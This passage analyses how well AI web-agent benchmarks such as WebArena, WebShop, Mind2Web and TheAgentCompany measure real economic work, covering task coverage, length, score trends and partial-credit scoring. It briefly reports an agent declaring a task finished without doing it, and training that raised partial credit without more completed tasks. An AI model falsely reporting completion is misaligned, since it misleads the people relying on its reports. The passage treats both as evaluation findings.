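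Wang and colleagues found a similar imbalance in skills. The benchmarks concentrated on two of the 41 skills, "getting information" and "working with computers". To estimate how much each skill matters in the economy, they weighted the number of workers in each occupation by O\*NET's rating of the skill's importance in that job. On this measure, getting information accounts for 3.1% of employment and working with computers for 2.4%.

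If all 41 skills were equally important, each would have a 2.4% share, and any two would have about five per cent. By that standard, getting information is more important than the average skill, and working with computers is about average. The figures don't show that the benchmarks test something trivial, but the benchmarks largely leave out the other 39 skills, especially those that involve dealing with people, such as coordinating, advising and supervising.

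### Two tasks and the nearest jobs

A reader can roughly do this matching by hand, then estimate how much of a job the task represents. "Cancel order 3021", one of the WebArena tasks that Open Philanthropy quoted, is a good example. The agent does it as the shop's owner, in the store-management system.

The nearest occupation in O\*NET is online merchant. Its task list, as reproduced in Cleveland State Community College's *online merchants*, includes cancelling orders because of customer requests or problems with stock or delivery, so the match is close. The same list has eight other tasks:

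- answering customers' questions and complaints
- buying goods to resell
- setting prices
- calculating taxes and shipping costs
- writing product descriptions
- producing product images
- uploading images and other media
- working out revenue and expenses

O\*NET OnLine's *Job Duties Custom List 13-1199.06* adds preparing marketing material, and another O\*NET OnLine page for the same occupation adds developing business plans, which brings the total to at least 11 tasks. If each took the same amount of time, cancelling orders would be at most one eleventh of the job, or about 9%. WVU's *online merchants* gives a median salary of $81,270, so that share would be worth roughly $7,400 a year.

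This is almost certainly too high, because a shop that had to spend a day every fortnight cancelling orders would soon go out of business. The WebArena task also covers only the last part of what O\*NET describes. A merchant has to read the customer's message or notice that the stock has run out, decide whether to cancel, and explain the decision to the customer. The task "Cancel order 3021" includes none of that. If carrying out the cancellation is a quarter of the work, the task represents about 2% of the job.

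One WebShop instruction is to buy white blackout shades, 66 inches by 66. The closest paid equivalent is probably procurement clerks' work ordering goods for an organisation. In the O\*NET ratings reproduced in Voorhees Center's *43 3061.00 Procurement Clerks*, "Perform buying duties when necessary" has an importance of 91 out of 100, and clerks do it hourly or more. This is a much better match than one might expect given WebShop's domain coverage of 8.7%.

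VAView's *Procurement Clerks* lists at least nine core tasks, including checking stock levels, reviewing requests from other departments and chasing late deliveries. If clerks spent equal time on each, buying would take up 11% of the job. Weighting the tasks by importance would hardly change this, because the five ratings from Voorhees Center are all between 86 and 91. Weighting by frequency might change it a lot, because clerks do most of the other rated tasks only daily. A generous estimate is that buying takes half of a clerk's time.

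The United States has about 53,650 procurement clerks, according to ASU's *Procurement Clerks*. Their buying would then amount to the work of about 6,000 full-time clerks on the lower estimate and 27,000 on the higher one. People in other occupations also buy things for their employers, so total paid buying is larger.

A WebShop purchase involves only part of a procurement clerk's work. Clerks compare prices, specifications and delivery dates from several suppliers. WebShop's agent compares prices and specifications within one shop, and doesn't have to consider delivery, payment or the supplier's reliability. An agent with a perfect WebShop score could take over some of the searching, but the score doesn't show how it would handle the rest of the work.

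These estimates are crude because O\*NET rates how important and how frequent a task is, but not how many hours it takes. Payroll or time-use records from a real shop could produce much better ones. Even under generous assumptions, the WebArena task makes up less than a tenth of the nearest job, yet the coverage measure would count the job family as fully covered.

### What the benchmarks' defenders can say

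Some of WebArena's tasks are work. Two of its four main sites, GitLab and the store-management system, are tools that people mostly use for their jobs or for serious projects. On GitLab, the agent acts for someone who maintains several popular software projects. Zhou and colleagues point out that many tasks need specialised knowledge. An average web user may not know how to create a product in a store-management system, or what a merge request is (a proposal to add someone's changes to a project's code).

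One WebArena task is to find the name and email address of the customer with a certain phone number. An office assistant might do this whole task as part of a day's work, so the example is a fair answer to Xu and colleagues' claim that the tasks have no association with real occupations.

Other tasks cover only a step that comes before the paid work. In one WebArena task, the user asks to see the merge requests assigned to them, and the agent succeeds by opening the page that lists them. A software developer is paid to read the proposed changes and decide whether they are good enough. The reply therefore shows that WebArena is relevant to these jobs and, for a few small tasks, representative of them, but not that an agent with a high score could do much of a developer's or shop owner's work.

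A broader defence is that using websites is part of many jobs, so a test of that skill is informative even if its tasks are artificial. TheAgentCompany provides some support for this. Xu and colleagues found that browsing was often the biggest obstacle in its office tasks. On many tasks that used the file-sharing program ownCloud, one of their agents got stuck because it couldn't close a welcome message. An agent that was good at using web pages would have got past that point, even if it had practised only on artificial tasks.

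How much this is worth depends on how large the component is and on what else limits the agent. Suppose a clerk spends 20% of the working day on websites, and an agent takes over all of that work without supervision. The clerk's other work still takes 80% of a day, so output per hour can rise by at most a quarter (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). The job doesn't disappear, because the agent can't do the other 80%.

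Better browsing also stops helping once something else becomes the obstacle. In another of TheAgentCompany's tasks, an agent asked a simulated colleague whom to introduce itself to next. The colleague named someone, but the agent declared the task finished without contacting her. WebShop, Mind2Web and WebArena would not have revealed this weakness because none of them includes colleagues.

Finally, one can object to using paid work as the standard, because people also spend a lot of their own time on shopping, booking and forms, and would be glad to have it back. Helping people with such errands was one of the hopes behind WebShop and Mind2Web. Wang and colleagues' weighting multiplies the number of workers by their salaries, so it gives no weight to an hour that someone spends comparing fridges for their own kitchen, though it would count the same hour if a procurement clerk did it for an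 employer.

The objection is right that errands matter to people, but this does less to support using the scores as evidence of economic impact. If an agent saves someone ten minutes on buying blackout shades, the economic statistics change only if the person does something different with that time, such as working longer, or if shops change how they sell because their customers are agents. An agent that took over most household shopping could be very valuable to its users and still barely change the figures for productivity and employment.

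## Checking how hard the tasks are and how difficulty is spread

Someone who runs an online shop might cancel an order in a minute and then spend a week preparing a sale. A benchmark with only one-minute tasks can't show whether an agent could handle the week's work. Readers therefore need to know how long the tasks take and how much that time varies. The usual measure is human completion time, the time a suitable person takes to do a task.

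### How long the tasks take people

Five students attempted 170 sampled WebArena tasks for Zhou and colleagues, taking 110 seconds per task on average. That is about 5.2 hours in total, so at most five of the tasks could have taken an hour or more.

Zhou and colleagues call WebArena's tasks "long-horizon", which was reasonable at the time. Their guidelines ruled out anything that took only one or two actions. For example, they considered clicking on the forum's science section too simple but accepted posting a greeting there.

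For Mind2Web, Deng and colleagues measured task length in actions. The average task takes 7.3 actions, while four older datasets in their comparison averaged between 3.6 and 5.4. One of their example tasks takes 14. If each action takes about ten seconds, the average task takes a little over a minute. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because they left out steps such as closing pop-up windows.

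On WebShop, expert shoppers went through 11.3 page states on average, or about one per action. Yao and colleagues report that people shopping on the real Amazon took 815 seconds (nearly 14 minutes) per purchase, while the agents took less than eight seconds. The shoppers' time may include breaks, since crowd workers can leave a page open while they do something else.

### Whether the tasks are all equally hard

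The tasks vary in difficulty. On WebShop, the experts' sessions ranged from four page states to 114. WebArena's tasks also vary a lot in difficulty for agents. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 80.2% of WebArena's forum tasks but only 17.2% of its multi-site tasks.

Difficulty can vary even between tasks with nearly the same wording. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 completed every version of the task for only four of the 61 WebArena templates they examined.

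The complaint is much more accurate about task length. Almost all of these tasks take a person between a few seconds and 15 minutes, while tasks in an ordinary office job can take from a minute to several months.

### What short tasks do to a score

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that an agent's chance of completing a task is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + t/h)

where t is the human completion time and h is the agent's time horizon, the human completion time of tasks that it completes half the time. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. When a task is four times as long as the horizon, the chance is 20%.

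Four agents with different time horizons take two benchmarks. The first benchmark has only two-minute tasks, roughly like WebArena. The second has equal numbers of two-minute, 15-minute, two-hour and 16-hour tasks.

| Agent's time horizon (illustration) | Score on two-minute tasks | Score on the mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 50% | 16% |
| 15 minutes | 88% | 38% |
| 2 hours | 98% | 62% |
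| 16 hours | 99.8% | 84% |

One of the two strongest agents can often finish two days' work and the other usually can't, so they differ greatly in what they could do for an employer. Their scores are 22 points apart on the mixed tasks but less than two points apart on the short ones. If the benchmark had 812 short tasks, one agent would fail about 13 and the other about two, and a dozen wrongly marked tasks could hide the difference.

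The short benchmark is better at comparing weak agents, separating the two weakest by 38 points, compared with 22 on the mixed benchmark. WebArena was therefore a sensible test for the agents of 2023, most of which could do very little. Scores on the mixed benchmark rise by a similar amount each time the horizon grows about eightfold, which is the kind of continuous scale that Open Philanthropy wanted.

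The formula treats length as the only source of difficulty, which is clearly wrong for WebArena. The students completed 78.24% of their tasks. If every task took 110 seconds, the formula would put their time horizon at less than seven minutes, but they could presumably complete much longer work, such as a term paper. Most of their failures must have had other causes, such as misreading the request. Agents can fail for similar reasons, and some of WebArena's reference answers are wrong, so even an agent with a very long horizon might not score close to 100%.

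### WebArena's scores since 2023

Steel.dev, a company that provides browsers for AI agents, keeps a list of published WebArena scores. The table shows the original result and some of the records since then.

| Date | System | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Zhou and colleagues' GPT-4 agent | 14.41% |
| August 2024 | Jace.AI's AWA-1.5 | 57.1% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | 58.1% |
| February 2025 | IBM's CUGA | 61.7% |
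| October 2025 | Claude Code with GBOX | 68.0% |
| December 2025 | ColorBrowserAgent | 71.2% |
| January 2026 | OpAgent | 71.6% |
| February 2026 | WebTactix | 74.3% |

WebTactix, which runs on DeepSeek-V3.2, completed 594 of 812 tasks, or 73.2%. The 74.3% figure excludes 13 tasks that the developers marked as not applicable.

Both figures are close to the students' 78.24%. The students attempted only 170 tasks, so their score has a margin of error of about six points either way, and the best agent may already match them. But the students are a modest standard, since many of their mistakes were careless.

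The record WebArena score dates from February 2026, and none of the ten highest scores is more recent. Steel.dev has added results since then, but the new ones near the top of its list come mostly from small or cheap models. Developers of the strongest models seem to have moved on to other tests, so the record probably understates what the best agents could now do on WebArena.

The scores also depend on the agent's harness, the software that shows the model each page, carries out its clicks and keeps track of what it has done. In October 2024, AgentOccam-Judge scored 45.7% with GPT-4 Turbo, up from 14.41% for an earlier version of GPT-4 in 2023. Much of that gain probably came from the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, advises reading the results of OpAgent and ColorBrowserAgent as those of a model and harness together. *Towards Enterprise-Ready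 Computer Using Generalist Agent* (Marreed, Oved and colleagues, 2025) likewise credits CUGA's rapid gains to repeated rounds of testing, analysis and refinement.

Better harnesses have helped even with tasks that span several sites. AgentOccam, which AgentOccam-Judge builds on, completed 25.0% of these. *WebNavigator* (2026) reports 72.9% for an agent that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and looked up routes in a stored graph of each site. The stored graph is a fair advantage, similar to that of an employee who already knows the company's software, but the score may not carry over to unfamiliar sites.

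### How models near the top do on office tasks

OpAgent scored 71.6% on WebArena using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 300 new tasks in 20 working applications modelled on services such as Slack, Salesforce and Google Drive. One task is to write a page of notes that summarises a support ticket about a faulty network connection and names the person responsible for it.

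Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 48.0% of these tasks with its best harness. It completed 65.9% of communication tasks, such as messaging and email, but only 41.3% of business operations tasks, which include accounting and customer support, and 37.5% of tasks that involved more than one application. The harness was different from OpAgent's, which may explain part of the drop, but a model of roughly this strength couldn't be relied on for routine office software.

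The newest models in the study did better. OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both completed 62.3% of the tasks, each in a harness designed for programming. Attempting all 300 tasks with GPT 6.1 Sol cost $166, or about 55 cents per task, including retries but not the cost of running the websites. That is cheap for a task that would take an employee five minutes, unless someone then has to find and fix the 38% that failed.

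Results on WorkBench, a set of 690 simulated workplace tasks, are more encouraging. According to a gentic.news report on Olly Styles's *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 89% of the tasks and did unintended harm on 2.5%. In 2024, GPT-4 had completed 43% and done harm, such as emailing the wrong person, on 26%. At a 2.5% rate, an agent that handled 40 such tasks a day would still make about one harmful mistake a day. A firm could get a lot of useful work from such an agent but would need to check anything that was hard to undo.

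Both tests use simulated offices, so neither shows how the agents would perform in a real company.

### Time horizons of hours instead of minutes

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people to complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise, then estimated each AI model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The tasks are largely in software. AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the researchers, gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as four hours and 50 minutes.

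In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is almost 900 times as long as the average WebArena task. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and METR estimated it was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

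WebArena's record, meanwhile, rose from 61.7% in early 2025 to 74.3%. Someone who followed only WebArena would have seen steady progress but missed how much longer the programming tasks AI could do had become. This fits the illustration for a benchmark of short tasks, although the lack of recent entries also held the record down.

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails, by definition, half of the tasks of that length, so a company can't hand it three days of work and expect to get it back finished. If the formula in the illustration held, the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes or less. METR's figures don't establish the 16-minute limit, but they do leave a large gap between sometimes finishing a long task and reliably finishing one.

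Success at software may also be a poor guide to other work. METR's graph shows progress in software engineering, but *Against the METR graph*, a Transformer article criticising how people use METR's results, notes that those who share the graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

An agent's time horizon in programming can't simply be applied to work on websites. In the same month that METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, the best agents that Kerboua and colleagues tested on WebArena-Pro failed 38% of browser tasks with a limit of 50 actions. Few of those tasks can take a person more than an hour.

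### Whether human time is a good measure for agents

Two tasks that take a person equally long may not be equally hard for an agent. WebArena includes the tasks "Fork metaseq", which means copying one project, and "Fork all repos from Facebook", which means copying many. They differ mainly in repetition, which a person finds boring but not hard.

How much repetition adds to a task's difficulty depends on how the agent works. If the agent copies each project by clicking and gets 98% of the copies right, its chance of copying 20 projects without a mistake is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%. If it can write a short program to copy them all, the twentieth project adds almost no difficulty. The time a human would take to complete the task is the same in both cases.

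Comparing WebShop with WebArena also suggests that the time a task takes people is at best a rough guide to how hard it is for agents. People took more than seven times as long over an Amazon purchase as over a WebArena task, yet early agents succeeded at 27% of the purchases and 14% of the WebArena tasks. The agents and scoring rules differed, so the evidence is weak.

Wang and colleagues object to measuring a task's difficulty by how long people take, because that time also depends on their abilities. They also don't want to count an agent's clicks, because the number depends on which actions the agent can take and how it approaches the task.

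One way to measure a task's complexity is to count the smallest steps in its workflow. A language model divides the record of an agent's attempt into steps that each have a goal, such as "Edit layout and theme", and groups small steps into larger ones. An agent's autonomy is then the highest complexity at which its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, such as 80%.

By this measure too, benchmarks contain few demanding tasks. Outside computing, business and office work, most fields had few or no tasks with a complexity above six. In software engineering, which had more high-complexity tasks, success fell sharply as complexity rose.

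The Facebook example shows a weakness in the method. Wang and colleagues deliberately combine repetitive actions into one step, so copying one project and copying 50 might get nearly the same complexity score. Measuring human time would at least show that copying 50 takes much longer. The evidence for the step count is also limited. Wang and colleagues asked a language model to compare tasks at neighbouring levels, and it rated the higher-level task as more complex in 82.6% of cases.

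Human time is also better than step counts for estimating how much money an agent would save by completing a task, because time is easier to price. At an online merchant's median pay of about $39 an hour, 110 seconds of work is worth about $1.19, whereas a workflow step has no obvious price. Step counts may still be better for predicting which tasks an agent will fail.

### Harder tasks on the web

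Miyai and colleagues kept WebArena's four main sites and wrote 532 tasks for them that are more tedious than the originals. Some require the agent to remember a lot of information from one page, such as the review scores of every product in a category. Others involve arithmetic, such as adding up the comments on the top 40 posts in a forum. A third group requires the agent to read something on one page, such as the shop's pricing rules, and apply it later on another.

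They ran three models on both benchmarks with the same agent software, BrowserGym:

| Model | WebArena | WebChoreArena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.4% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.2% | 44.9% |

The gap between the weakest and strongest models was 23 points on WebArena and 42 on WebChoreArena. With AgentOccam as the software, the gaps were 12 and 31 points. As the illustration suggests, WebChoreArena's harder tasks separated the stronger models more clearly.

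Part of the difficulty comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They tested early ideas on a Claude-based agent and adjusted the tasks based on what it couldn't do. Such tasks are hard for the models of the time, but may not stay hard for long or be hard for people. The new tasks also weren't harder in every respect. Gemini 2.5 Pro, again with BrowserGym, completed 40.0% of those that involved several sites, compared with 17.2% on WebArena.

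*WebArena-Pro* used a similar filter, discarding any candidate task that an agent solved on its first attempt. This leaves room for improvement at the top of the scale but removes easy tasks that could help compare weaker agents. The best score still rose quickly, from 37.0% in an earlier abstract to 62.3% in November 2026. Some of that increase came from adding the programming harnesses, which raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's own score to 48.0%.

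### Whether longer chores are more like jobs

A longer task isn't necessarily closer to paid work. By Wang and colleagues' count, WebChoreArena involves only nine of the 41 O\*NET work activities, while WebArena involves 18. WebChoreArena's tasks require more memory and arithmetic but fewer kinds of skill. A business would hardly pay a person to do some of them by hand. For example, an analyst who needed the number of comments on 40 posts would probably get it from the forum's database.

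*WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar et al., 2024) is closer to office work. It runs on ServiceNow, a platform that many large companies use to manage equipment, staff requests and other internal business. The earlier WorkArena benchmark tested single operations on the platform, such as filling in a form. *WorkArena++* combines these operations into 341 longer workflows. To set up a new employee, for example, the agent has to find the right page, create an account, open the catalogue, order a laptop and register it in the employee's name.

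Other workflows require some judgement. The agent might have to reassign work from busy employees to less busy ones, or choose the investments with the highest expected return within a budget. In 52 of the workflows, the request is impossible, and the agent has to recognise this and sometimes explain why.

Each workflow comes in two versions, for a total of 682 tasks. In one, the agent gets a list of steps. In the other, it gets a ticket with the details of the case and has to look up the procedure in the company's knowledge base. In an expenses task, for example, an agent with the list is told to find certain entries and delete the duplicates. An agent with the ticket is told only to complete the task, and has to find the company's expense rules and work out what they require.

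Boisvert and colleagues found that the benchmark was quite hard for the agents of 2024 and fairly easy for people. The ticket version is more realistic because employees often have to find out how to do a task before they can do it. It tests this without lengthening the underlying work, which suggests that how much is left out of the instructions can matter as much as how long the task takes.

Even so, these workflows are short. Setting up an employee's account and laptop might take an experienced person 15 minutes, whereas the projects in some newer tests of professional work take many hours. The workflows also have to end in a result that a program can check, such as a correct database entry. This excludes much of an IT worker's day, including diagnosing a colleague's laptop when the colleague can't describe the problem.

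## Reading partial-credit scores

Suppose an agent creates a new employee's account correctly but orders the wrong laptop. A pass-or-fail benchmark gives it zero, the same as an agent that never logged in. Many benchmarks award partial credit instead, but critics object that these scores have no clear economic meaning.

The objection applies to two widely reported figures, WebShop's task score and Mind2Web's step success rate. It doesn't apply to WebArena's headline success rate, because WebArena marks each task as passed or failed.

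### WebShop's task score

In WebShop, the reward for a purchase is

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + price met) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

"Price met" is 1 if the product is within the budget and 0 otherwise, and the extra 1 in the denominator accounts for the price. The type match is normally 1, but falls to 0.5, 0.1 or 0 when the product seems to be of a different kind. Yao and colleagues included it because different kinds of products can share many features. Butter and plant-based meat, for example, may both be cruelty-free and come in packs of two. The task score is the average reward multiplied by 100.

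The instruction to buy sneakers has two attributes (waterproof and soft-soled), one option (black and blue) and a price limit of $90, so the denominator is four. If an agent buys a waterproof, soft-soled pair for $80 in red, the reward is (2 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4, or 0.75, but the buyer would probably return them. A pair that isn't waterproof but meets every other requirement also earns 0.75. So does a pair that costs $91 but meets every other requirement, though some buyers would be happy to keep it.

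You also can't always tell from a reward what went wrong. The agent that tried to buy the hand-painted pillow cover earned 0.25 without choosing a size or colour. If there were four requirements, it may have bought a pillow cover that met one, or a product with a type match of only 0.5 that met two.

A completed task always earns the full reward, so anyone who has both the task score and the success rate can work out how much credit the failures earned:

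average credit for a failure = (task score − success rate) ÷ (100 − success rate)

| Shopper | Task score | Success rate | Average credit for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the first search result | 45.6 | 9.6% | 0.40 |
| Agent that imitates people | 59.9 | 29.1% | 0.43 |
| The same agent after further training | 62.4 | 28.7% | 0.47 |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% | 0.56 |

In WebShop, pasting the instruction into the search box and buying the first result achieves more than half of an expert shopper's task score but about a sixth of the expert's success rate.

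Yao and colleagues also tried buying the first result on the real Amazon. The task score was almost the same, at 45.8, but the success rate was twice as high, at 19%. They used only 100 instructions, so the 19% could be off by about eight points either way. Even so, a task score of about 46 is a poor guide to how often the shopper bought what the instruction asked for.

The further training in the table used reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. It raised the task score by 2.5 points, while the success rate fell by 0.4 points. That fall is two purchases out of 500, which could easily be chance, so the training probably did little or no harm. But there is no sign that it helped the agent complete more purchases.

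After the training, the agent visited about half as many pages per purchase and looked at fewer products. The extra credit came from higher scores on attributes, type and price, while its score for choosing the right options, such as size or colour, fell from 45.2 to 38.9 out of 100. On Amazon, too, the task score rose, from 61.5 to 65.9, while the success rate fell from 27% to 25%. These results are unsurprising, since the training rewarded partial credit.

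### Mind2Web's steps and tasks

For Mind2Web, Deng and colleagues reported a step success rate (the share of steps that are fully correct), a task success rate, and two measures that each cover part of a step:

- Element accuracy is the share of steps at which the agent picks an acceptable button, link or text box.
- Operation F1 measures how closely the predicted operation matches the recorded one, including any text to type or option to select.

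F1 combines the share of predicted words that are right with the share of right words that the agent predicted. Suppose the recorded operation is "type New York" and the agent predicts "type York". Both predicted words are right, but the agent needed three, so the F1 is 0.8. For a click, the F1 is either 1 or 0.

Most steps in Mind2Web are clicks, so an agent can score well on operation F1 by always predicting "click". *Ponder & Press* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that such an agent gets over 80%, and omits the measure from its main results for that reason. None of the agents in the original Mind2Web paper scored above 76.8%, though the comparison is rough because *Ponder & Press* used a later version of the benchmark that includes screenshots.

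Step success rate is a much better measure, because the agent also has to find the right element. The trouble comes when someone uses it to judge how many tasks an agent could complete. These are the results for the two best models on whole tasks, which are a larger and a smaller version of Google's Flan-T5:

| Test setting | Larger model: steps | Larger model: tasks | Smaller model: steps | Smaller model: tasks |
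|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks on familiar websites (252 tasks) | 52.0% | 5.2% | 50.3% | 7.1% |
| Unfamiliar websites (177 tasks) | 38.9% | 5.1% | 35.3% | 1.1% |
| Unfamiliar domains (912 tasks) | 39.6% | 2.9% | 37.3% | 2.7% |

On familiar websites, the larger model got more steps right but completed fewer tasks, so the ranking depends on the measure. This reversal deserves little weight, because the larger model completed about 13 tasks and the smaller one about 18, a difference that could be luck, and the larger model was ahead on both measures in the other two settings. Over all 1,341 tasks, the larger model completed about 48 and the smaller one about 45. The larger model's lead in steps, which was between two and four points in every setting, added very few completed tasks.

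Multiplying step success rates can also give a poor estimate of task success. An average task has 7.3 steps. If each step had an independent 52% chance of being right, the chance of getting them all right would be 0.52 to the power of 7.3, or about 0.8%. The larger model completed 5.2% of tasks, more than six times as many.

One reason is that tasks differ in length, and short ones are far easier to complete. At 52% per step, the chance of completing a task is 14% if it has three steps and 0.04% if it has twelve. An equal mix of the two would give a success rate of about 7%, even though the average length is 7.5 steps.

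Another reason is that errors cluster. The model's step success rate was 52% on familiar websites and 39% on unfamiliar ones, so its accuracy depends on the website. Suppose it got 73% of steps right on half of the tasks and 31% on the other half. The average would still be 52%, but it would complete about 5% of 7.3-step tasks, nearly all of them from the easier half. Both effects probably contribute, and without knowing how large they are, nobody can reliably convert a step success rate into a task success rate.

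Supplying the human's earlier actions is also like having someone correct the agent after each mistake. At a step success rate of 52%, this person would have to correct about 3.5 steps in an average task and check the other 3.8, so doing the task alone would almost certainly be quicker.

### Which figure gets reported

*AgentBench* reported the average reward for WebShop and the step success rate for Mind2Web. Its main results table gives no success rate for whole tasks on either benchmark. GPT-4 scored 61.1 on WebShop and 29.0 on Mind2Web. A reader who mistook these scores for task completion rates would think GPT-4 could complete most shopping tasks and more than a quarter of tasks on other websites.

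In the original papers, agents' task completion rates were much lower than their partial-credit scores. The WebShop agents with task scores of about 60 succeeded on 29% of purchases. GPT-4 got 30.1% of steps right on Mind2Web's unfamiliar websites but completed only 2% of tasks.

WebShop's scores in *AgentBench* were much higher than those of the other seven tests and would have dominated a plain average. *AgentBench* therefore divides each model's score on a test by the average score of all 27 models on that test, which was 30.7 for WebShop and 11.6 for Mind2Web. GPT-4's overall result of 4.01 means that it scored about four times as high as the average model. The adjustment keeps WebShop from dominating the overall result, but the WebShop component still measures partial credit.

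A "success rate" may include partial credit. In *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), a language model scores each attempt at a task. Scores above 7 count as complete and scores from 4 to 7 as partial, and the paper's "task success rate" counts both. The researchers also recorded a strict rate that counts only complete attempts, but used it for diagnosis and not as their main result.

Researchers can easily avoid this confusion by publishing both figures, as Kerboua and colleagues did for WebArena-Pro. Its success rate counts only tasks in which the agent meets every requirement, and a separate partial score gives the share of requirements met. A requirement also counts as failed if it depends on another that the agent failed, so an agent can't earn credit for sending a report it never wrote.

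*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, also reports both partial credit and full passes, and its results show that partial credit can be more sensitive to the choice of judge. Language models graded some of the work. In the conversational tasks, Anthropic's Opus had the highest average reward when OpenAI's Sol was the judge, but Google's Gemini led by 0.571 to 0.566 when Opus was the judge. Opus had the most full passes under both judges. With only 25 tasks, none of these differences was statistically conclusive.

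### Points for checkpoints

Longer tasks usually earn partial credit through checkpoints, which are intermediate milestones worth a set number of points. Xu and colleagues score a task in TheAgentCompany as follows:

score = ½ × (points earned ÷ points available) + ½ × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

One task is to download the code for a database program, build it and start a server. If each stage were worth one point, an agent that did everything except start the server would earn two thirds of the points but score 0.33. The second half of the formula strongly rewards finishing the task, which makes the score harder to inflate than WebShop's.

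The best agent in the 2025 version of the paper, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39.3% and completed 30.3% of tasks. The completed tasks account for 30.3 points of the score, leaving 9.0 points for the other 69.7% of tasks, an average score of 12.9% per unfinished task. Because the formula halves the credit for checkpoints, the agent must have earned an average of about 26% of the available points on those tasks.

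A plain average of checkpoint points would have given the agent about 48% for the same work, so the formula lowers the headline score by nine percentage points.

The same calculation gives about 27% for the next two models in the results and 18% for GPT-4o. The runners-up weren't necessarily better than Gemini at partial work, because each model failed a different set of tasks. The tasks that the strongest model failed were probably harder on average.

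Partial-credit scores also depend on how the designers divide up a task. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), which builds on TheAgentCompany, criticizes the original tasks for often having fewer than three checkpoints, each worth a lot of points. That makes scores jumpy and makes it hard to see whether an agent failed at finding the data, doing the calculation or delivering the result. Its own tasks have three to five checkpoints each.

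A benchmark with more checkpoints still needs a rule for counting the ones an agent half completes. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) introduces a benchmark for web agents with three measures of partial success. The strictest is the share of checkpoints the agent completes in full. A looser one gives credit for the correct steps within each checkpoint.

Suppose a task has three checkpoints, and an agent gets both steps right in the first, one of two in the second, and seven of eight in the third. The agent has failed the task, but it scores 33% on the strict measure, which counts only completed checkpoints, and 79% on the looser one, which averages the fraction of steps it got right in each checkpoint.

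*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, averages 27 checkpoints per task. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, so it must have earned an average of about 43% of the credit on the tasks it failed. On the longest tasks, completion fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high.

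Readers can learn very little about the agents by comparing this 43% with the 26% from TheAgentCompany, because the two benchmarks define their checkpoints very differently.

### What unfinished work is worth to an employer

An employer needs to know how much of a person's time an agent saves. Suppose that a task takes a person 60 minutes. An agent tries it first, and the person spends 10 minutes checking the result. The agent succeeds 30% of the time, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro in TheAgentCompany. Then

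expected human time = checking time + chance of failure × (time to undo mistakes + time to finish the work)

The answer depends mostly on what happens after a failure:

| After a failed attempt (illustration) | Extra human time per failure | Expected human time | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's work saves 26% of the time | 44.4 minutes | 41 minutes | 0% |
| The person starts again | 60 minutes | 52 minutes | 17% |
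| The person spends 15 minutes undoing mistakes, then starts again | 75 minutes | 62.5 minutes | 33% |

The agent gets the same score in all three cases. In the first, it saves nearly a third of the person's time, and it would save a little even if it never completed a task. In the third, the employer would be slightly better off without the agent.

The 26% in the first row is the share of points we calculated for unfinished tasks in TheAgentCompany. Using it here assumes that a quarter of the points means a quarter of the time, which may well be wrong because Xu and colleagues assigned points by how important a checkpoint was, not by how long it took.

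Whether unfinished work saves time depends heavily on the task, so neither all-or-nothing scoring nor partial credit suits every task. If an agent is supposed to copy 20 software projects and copies 15, someone else can copy the other five. WebArena would score this attempt as zero, which understates its value. If an agent is supposed to buy black-and-blue sneakers and buys red ones, WebShop would give it 0.75, but the buyer now has to return the red pair and still find the right one.

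The illustration also assumes that the person catches every mistake. If they miss one failure in five, and each missed failure adds two hours of work later, the 52 minutes in the middle row becomes about 60 and the saving disappears. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that its agents were good at individual actions but lost track of instructions, overlooked messages that arrived partway through and guessed when they should have asked the user. A person could easily miss the resulting errors, since an expense claim with one wrong figure looks much like a correct one.

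Checking is a bigger problem for short tasks because it uses up a larger share of the time an agent could save. The average WebArena task took people 110 seconds. If checking takes a minute and unfinished work is worth nothing, an agent has to succeed on more than 55% of tasks to save any time. At the record success rate of 74.3%, it would save about 22 seconds per task.

The cost of running the agent also reduces the saving. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost an average of $4.20 per task in TheAgentCompany. At the online merchant's pay of $39 an hour, that equals about six and a half minutes of a person's time, which would cancel most of the eight minutes saved in the middle row. Models of the same ability have since become cheaper, so this matters less than it did in 2025.

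### The case for partial credit

When most agents fail most tasks, their success rates are nearly the same, but partial credit can show which agents made more progress. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the example of two agents that fail a two-hour task, one after completing eight of its ten parts and the other after completing one. The first is closer to being useful. The paper recommends weighting each part by how critical it is, and says that partial scores are most informative where partial completion is "possible and valuable".

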